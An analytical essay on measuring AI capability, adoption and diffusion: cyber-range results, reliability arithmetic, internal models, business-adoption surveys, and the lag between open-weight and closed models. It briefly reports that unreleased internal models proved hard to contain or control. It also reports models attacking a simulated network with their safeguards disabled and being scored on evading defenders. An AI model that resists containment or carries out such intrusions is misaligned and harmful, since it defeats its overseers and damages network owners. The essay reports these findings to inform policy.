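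The institute's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, imitated a small, weakly defended company network and took 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. The institute then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median time for a successful run fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on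 its ranges before.

The conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of defenders may matter most, because the models had no one to evade. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside company's evaluation from September, gives GPT-6 Astra 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

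Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, the institute reported that the same model had beaten a hardened network in every attempt. Both results may be right, because the testers used different targets and probably different budgets. But a minister who had seen only Irregular's September report would have had much less reason to worry about the model.

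The institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Results from a simulated company network are good evidence of this capability, though they cover only one network.

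### Why passing a test does not make a capability mature

A capability is mature when it works reliably enough for practical use, but reliability falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a job has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the job. Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, but they can also build on it and make things worse.

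The same arithmetic explains how a small improvement can look like a large one. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, reliability per step would have risen only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

A 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept. If a model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and b in METR's curve is set to 1 for illustration, its 80% horizon is four hours and its 99% horizon is about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded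 at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the model always succeeded at could use it for those straight away.

A perfect record can mislead when there are few trials. A model with a true success rate of 78% has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in 12 trials out of 12.

How much reliability a user needs depends on the consequences of failure. A bank can't use a payment system that fails 70% of the time, but a criminal might accept that failure rate in an attack tool, since five independent attempts with a 30% chance of success each give an 83% chance of at least one success. A failed attack may alert the defenders, but a harmful use can still become practical well before most legitimate ones. A regulator who waited for a capability to become dependable enough for business could therefore act too late.

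### Models the public cannot see

These methods mostly describe models that have been released or soon will be, but developers have stronger ones. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests have found them hard to contain or control. According to Axios, many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

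The companies have also published figures on how much they use AI in their own research, which is one form of internal deployment. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on such tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

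Google DeepMind was more cautious. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

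Each company measured something different, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic estimated who leads the work, OpenAI counted finished tasks, and Google DeepMind looked at how fast its models improve. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up the company's progress much if the slow part were running experiments or deciding which ones to run.

METR has looked inside one of these companies, Anthropic. It estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,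 so that competitors wouldn't see it. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning, though METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. The report adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders without direct access to a model have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks, usually at release. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 that Anthropic reserves for approved organisations, includes a summary by METR (2026). METR judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks whose results can be checked, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR wrote the first draft of the summary and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it in between.

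Analysts can also use the dates of tests and company statements to work out the minimum time a developer had a model before releasing it. METR's observations about Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November, so a version good enough to test existed at least 47 days before customers could use it. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch. In August OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The actual gaps are longer, since the developer had each model before the testers did. Analysts can't tell from these gaps how much stronger the next model is, and a developer may change a model between the test and the release.

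Employees' accounts can cover models that have no system card or release date, but they are hard to assess. Employees may know a lot about one project and little about another, they may disagree about what "far more powerful" means, and reporters often can't name them. The Axios report is good evidence that stronger models exist and worry the people who work with them, but a government can't tell from it whether such a model could, for example, break into a hospital network that someone is monitoring.

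Axios also reported that staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Keeping it internal could also leave outsiders with less information about it, because most of the dates, independent scores and system cards they now have exist only because a company was preparing to sell the model.

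## How do analysts measure how much of this capability is in use?

In early November 2026, 25% of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Payment records from September suggest that more than half were paying for it, and a survey of executives in November 2025 indicated that 78% of American workers were at firms that used it. These figures could all be right, because each measures something different. A government considering a restriction needs to know how many people it would affect and how much of their work involves AI, but headline figures seldom show either.

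### Asking businesses

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a sample of 1.2 million. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, when the bureau first asked, and about 10% did in late 2025. The share then jumped to about 18%, mostly because the bureau had changed the question.

*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how the survey's wording has changed. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", so a baker who used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. The new question asked about "any of its business functions", and the same baker would answer yes. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing AI with "Super Intelligence or SI" because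 of an executive order, though the question explains that SI used to be called AI.

The change of name seems to have had little effect on measured AI use so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's compilation of the Census figures, puts use at 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. After the change, 13.9% of firms didn't know whether they used AI, up from 10% or 11% a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

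The EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, surveys firms with ten or more employees. It found that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Other analysts look at what firms buy. Ramp, an American company that handles business payments, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses did so in September 2026, and Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives the figure as 55.9%, from a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, and payment records omit free tools and can't show whether anyone used a subscription.

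### Asking workers

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 each quarter on their use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. About 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. Outside work, 54.8% of working-age adults used it in the second quarter of 2026, up from 45.9% a year earlier, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

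The survey also covers individual tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation. Workers ticked the tasks they did, then the ones for which they regularly used AI. Their answers give the share of workers doing each task who regularly use AI for it.

### Counting conversations

AI companies can see what people do with their products. For the Anthropic Economic Index, software matches anonymised conversations with Claude to a US government list of job tasks. Anthropic (2026) also has Claude answer set questions about each transcript, such as whether the use was for work, how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. OpenAI similarly analysed its users' messages in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), and found that more than 70% of those sent in mid-2025 were unrelated to work.

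A product's usage records don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover far more activity than a survey could. But they leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and its users aren't representative of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, but 3.4% of American jobs. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations.

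The classifying software also usually has no information about the user's job, so it may count both a lawyer revising a contract and a nurse tidying up a report as editing a document. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations went into that category, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. When they compared their own survey with records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 on which tasks people use AI for.

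Microsoft produces the main cross-country estimates. It scales up anonymised activity on its own platforms to each country's working-age population, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*. In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first, at 70.1%, and the United States 21st, at 31.3%. The estimates cover only selected websites and apps, so they miss AI built into other software, and Our World in Data warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

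| Source | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | A firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% of US firms (to 1 November 2026) |
| Eurostat | A firm with ten or more staff uses AI | 20.0% of EU firms (2025) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | An executive reports any of seven kinds of AI | Firms employing 78% of US workers (November 2025) |
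| Ramp | A firm paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% of firms in the sample (September 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | A worker uses generative AI for the job | 41% of US workers (November 2025) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | An adult uses generative AI outside work | 54.8% of US adults aged 18–64 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Microsoft | A person used a selected AI site or app | 31.3% in the US, 17.8% worldwide (first quarter of 2026) |

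### Why the figures disagree

Analysts can get different but equally accurate figures for AI use, depending on whether they count firms that use AI, workers at those firms, or workers who use it themselves. Suppose one firm with 900 workers uses AI and nine firms with 11 workers each do not. Then 10% of the firms use AI, but 90% of the workers (900 of 999) are at a firm that uses it. If only 300 people at the large firm use it themselves, 30% of all workers use AI.

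The American economy looks a little like this example. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers. About 41% of them reported using AI in October 2026, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees, according to Willison's chart of the Census data.

The Census Bureau's figure for AI use in late 2025 is 18%, while the figure from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, is 78%. Allen thinks differences in who gets counted explain most of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, makes that doubtful, because weighting the bureau's answers by employment raises its figure only to 32%, still 46 points below the executive survey's. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap. The executives could report using any of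 seven technologies, including robotics and self-driving vehicles, whereas the Census question covers only the past two weeks. Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

Estimates for individuals also differ. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's figure for the United States was 31.3%, while the Real-Time Population Survey found that 51.3% of working-age adults used generative AI outside work. The two cover slightly different age ranges, but that can't explain the 20-point gap. Someone who uses AI inside a search engine or a photo editor might answer yes to the survey but not appear in Microsoft's count.

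### How much people use it

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month and someone who works with an AI agent all day both count as users in most of these figures. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that more than two thirds regularly used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

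The share of working time that people save by using generative AI may be the most useful single measure of how deeply it is used. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts this share at 2.2% across all American workers in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. That is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week. The figure comes from workers' own estimates, and few people can say accurately how long a task would have taken without AI.

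Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least half of workers use AI in 40% of occupations, but that fewer than 3% of individual tasks reach the same level of adoption. No task has an adoption rate above 70%, so people who do nearly identical work differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it.

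### The gap between possible and actual use

To estimate unused capability, analysts need to compare what AI could do in each job with what people use it for. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) does this with a measure called observed exposure, which has three inputs:

- The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks in about 800 occupations.
- Ratings published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2023 estimate whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise.
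- Records of Claude conversations show which tasks people use it for.

A task counts as covered if the 2023 ratings consider it feasible and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, and use in which a person works with Claude gets a weight of one half. Anthropic then averages over the tasks in an occupation, according to the time each one takes. In simplified form:

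coverage = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

Here, s is the share of working time a task takes and w is its weight. Suppose a clerk spends 30% of the week on data entry that the company has automated with Claude (weight 1), 40% on letters written with Claude's help (weight 0.5), and 30% on phone calls without Claude (weight 0). The coverage is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.5, or 50%.

According to the ratings, language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic found coverage of only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for some tasks rated as feasible, such as authorising drug refills. The company suggests that legal limits and the need for particular software or human checking hold back some uses.

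The 61-point gap in computing is a poor estimate of unused capability, because some flaws in the comparison widen it and others narrow it. Work done alongside Claude gets only half weight, so programmers who used it that way for every task could not exceed 50% coverage. The records also leave out ChatGPT and other rivals, so a firm that runs its customer service on another company's model would appear to have automated nothing. But the capability ratings date from early 2023 and are based on a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time. Today's agents can do far more, so the true gap may be larger. The usage data are also old, from August and November 2025.

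Anthropic acknowledges that the method involves judgement at every step, but says the ranking of occupations hardly changes when it makes different choices. That is reassuring about which jobs are most exposed, but less so about the percentages, which could all halve without changing the ranking.

The unusual mix of Claude users also affects the results. Anthropic found that occupations with more observed exposure had slightly weaker official forecasts of job growth. When Yin and Ogut adjusted the measure to match the makeup of the American workforce, the association shrank by 45%. They recommend using usage records to study how active users work, rather than to infer how much the whole workforce uses AI.

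A survey of workers avoids some of these problems because it includes non-users and customers of every AI company. Bick and colleagues compared adoption rates from their survey with several sets of capability ratings. The ratings explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on the set. Clerical workers used AI less than the ratings predicted, perhaps because of privacy and compliance rules or limited technical skills. People with a lot of freedom in how they worked tended to use it more than predicted.

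### Predicting the ceiling from the early curve

The take-up of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it runs out of new users. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, and K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use it. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

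Early on, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is close to A(t) ≈ K × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt). K and t₀ then appear only as a product, so early data can't separate them. A low ceiling with an early midpoint looks the same as a high ceiling with a late one. For example, two technologies could both start at 1% adoption with r equal to 1 per year, but have ceilings of 30% and 90%. Their adoption rates would be 2.6% and 2.7% after one year, 6.1% and 6.9% after two, and 30% and 90% after ten. The Census figure for AI fell by 1.4 points between two successive surveys in early 2026, so ordinary noise could easily hide the early difference.

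Analysts made roughly this mistake in 2025. A chart of the Census data that September showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12%, with a title describing a downward trend. Willison later updated the chart and found that use at large firms, measured with the broader question, rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October.

Growth among all American firms has also sped up. In the Census figures that Kent Applied compiled, use rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks. A logistic curve is steepest at half its ceiling. If adoption followed a logistic curve, the faster growth after mid-April would mean that the 19.8% of firms using AI at that point was less than half the ceiling, so at least about 40% would eventually use it. But better models and lower prices can raise the ceiling, and the faster growth might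 be a response to new products rather than a stage in a fixed curve.

### Is AI a "normal technology"?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, people start using them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work to get the full benefit. AI may speed up the early steps but not the last one much, because that step depends on retraining staff, rewriting rules and deciding who is responsible for mistakes.

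Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building around the flow of work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect particular caution where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. They cited an earlier round of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

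The 2026 data mostly suggest that AI use is shallow. Workers save about 52 minutes a week, and most firms that use AI confine it to a few functions. In the Census survey for the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on employment, according to Tabarrok.

The evidence on breadth is less favourable. More than half of working-age Americans took up generative AI outside work within four years of ChatGPT's launch. They could do so partly because they needed no new equipment or permission. An earlier edition of the Anthropic index found that AI was spreading from a few regions and tasks, as 20th-century technologies did, but faster. Use inside AI companies is even further ahead, as shown by the share of their code that AI now writes.

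It is also unclear whether organisations are the main cause of the delay. Independent workers use AI more than the capability ratings predict, and clerical workers less, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. But Bick and colleagues also find that people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, and that using it at work leads to using it at home. They suggest that each person has to learn the tool once and then finds new uses for it. If so, use could deepen faster than it would if it depended on reorganisation. An AI agent that can operate a company's existing software may also require less reorganisation than electric motors did. Much of the 2026 data on depth comes from the first half of the year, before the release of the strongest current models, so it is too early to rule out a faster increase.

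### What adoption rates mean for restrictions

Slow adoption gives governments time. The share of American firms using AI grew by 7.3 percentage points in the 46 weeks to early October 2026. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI around the end of 2029. The time is most useful for making rules about organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that have to change their procedures before they can rely on AI. The average worker would also lose little from a halt at present, but the effect would vary widely. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI last winter. Dependence on deployed systems can build up there long before it shows in a national figure.

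AI use could keep growing during a training pause because existing models would remain available. More firms could buy a model, and workers who use AI for one task could start using it for others. Even for the tasks where AI use is most common, at least 30% of the people who do them don't yet use AI.

Adoption rates are a poor guide to how much time there is to prevent misuse. A criminal group can start using a model to break into networks without retraining thousands of staff or consulting a compliance department, and a few such groups can do a lot of damage while barely affecting adoption statistics. The general surveys also don't separate particular capabilities. The Census question covers everything from marketing chatbots to cameras that check products for defects, so it doesn't measure how many firms use AI to find flaws in their software. Providers could estimate that number for the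 models they host, but not for downloaded copies.

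## How fast does a capability spread from its first developer to others?

In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by roughly three to eight months on most measurements. If a company released a flaw-finding model in January and withdrew it a day later, people could probably download one about as good by September. The lag varies with the capability and how analysts measure it, and it could change because it depends on how other developers catch up.

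### How other developers catch up

Other developers may work out a method independently or find it in published research. They may also train their own model on another model's outputs, a technique often called distillation. Thieves may copy the weights, and a competitor may release a similar model. Halting the first developer's deployment affects few of these routes.

| Route | Effect of halting the first developer's deployment |
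|---|---|
| Independent development | None directly, and rivals already know that the capability is possible |
| Published research | None on papers that are already out |
| Training on another model's outputs | Rivals get no new outputs but keep those they have collected |
| Theft | Little, because the developer still has the weights |
| Release by a competitor | None, unless the halt also covers the competitor |

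Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to estimate how much closing one route would delay a substitute. Each route has a rate, which is the average number of times per year it would deliver a substitute. The expected wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. If, for illustration, independent development has a rate of 0.5, rival releases 0.8, training on outputs 0.5 and theft 0.2, the total is 2.0 and a substitute arrives after six months on average. A halt that completely ended training on outputs would lower the total to 1.5 and lengthen the average wait to eight months. The formula assumes that the routes don't affect one another, but a real halt might make rivals work harder on their own versions.

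A halt obstructs training on a model's outputs more than it obstructs other routes, so its effect depends on how much rivals rely on such training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that training on outputs lets a developer approach a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing, and that the saving can be much larger for a narrow skill. This training needs little text by AI standards. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to transfer the reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models. MiniMax, one of three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of training on Claude's outputs, may have collected 100 billion.

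Copies made by training on a model's outputs are worse than the original. On a competition mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, one copy scored 72.6%, and a copy about a twentieth of that size scored 28.9%. Epoch AI also expects that a model needs a lot of its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that training on outputs cannot fully explain how close Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, came to the leading American models.

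Developers have reproduced each other's work quickly from limited public information. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its announcement. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories released similar models within months.

### How the same capability gets cheaper to train

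Catching up also gets cheaper over time. Algorithmic progress is the usual name for improvements in software and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the amount required at the start. A fall by a factor of F takes ln F / ln g years.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of the Mechanize essay) wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI. His paper *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, a rival with 100 chips could train an equally capable one just as fast after about 4.2 years at the low rate (ln 100 / ln 3) or 1.1 years at the high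 rate (ln 100 / ln 60).

Better chips reduce the cost further. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the cost of training would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years in the slow case, and the time in the fast case would hardly change.

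The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, and not later refinement. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some of the later refinement. For each level on an index of general capability, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median of these lines gives a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60. For the following year, the author expected a lower factor of 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

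*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review from Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At a factor of 10, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in two years.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and stages of training. Analysts also have few data points, since companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, and a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computing. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

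Much of the progress may also come from data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues this from experience, without detailed evidence. Developers have moved from training on raw web pages to training on carefully filtered text and text written by other models. Analysts usually count only the computing that went into the new model and leave out the stronger model that wrote its training text, which makes progress look faster. If this explains much of the estimated speed, the cost of catching up falls quickly only while rivals can use a leading model, so a deployment halt would slow them more than the table suggests. However, some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' text and still found very fast progress.

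Earlier work implied that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual inventions at small scale and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the remainder appears only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

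Small developers gain less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the improvement is only 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take almost ten years.

### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get better performance for the same budget (the performance effect).

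Suppose a capability first appears in a training run that costs $1 billion, and the cost of reproducing it falls tenfold a year. A company with $100 million can train a model with that capability after one year, and a group with $1 million can do so after three. By then, the first company's $1 billion buys a run that would originally have cost $1 trillion, so that company probably has new capabilities that nobody else can afford. This performance effect, in which the same budget buys a more capable model, helps every developer but lets the biggest spenders stay in front. Their lead grows if they also raise their spending or keep their methods secret, and they have done both. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023.

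A government that wants to restrict one particular capability has to deal mainly with the access effect, which is the growth over time in the number of people who can obtain that capability. Last year's model for finding software flaws is just as useful to hackers even though the leader's next model may be far better. The leader's advantage can also disappear if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps. Voice imitation could go the same way, because once a cheap program can fool the listener, a better one adds little.

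### How far behind open-weight models are

Analysts measure the lag by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a new open-weight model. Using its general capabilities index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from its figure of three months in October 2025. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, some of them closed, have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

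The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, treats them like students taking an exam. It assumes that the probability p of a model solving a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then compares each model's ability with those of earlier models.

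With this method, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

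The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag for cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Epoch AI's research collection, *Open-weight models*, has the newest measurements.

| Source | Date | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best available | 4 months on average |
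| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | Best tested | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These lags are measured from a closed model's release, although its developer had it earlier and may have stronger unreleased ones. They also don't show how much better the best closed model has become in the meantime. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another index, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already had a score of 60 on that index.

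### Why the lag depends on the test

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. Developers choose which results to publish, and public test questions can end up in training data. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

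*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. But some private tests may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose set-ups can make the models perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers.

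A model's ranking on one skill can differ greatly from its results on a broader test. In July 2026 Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the leading models at attacking software. When tested on 41 known browser flaws, it never produced an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

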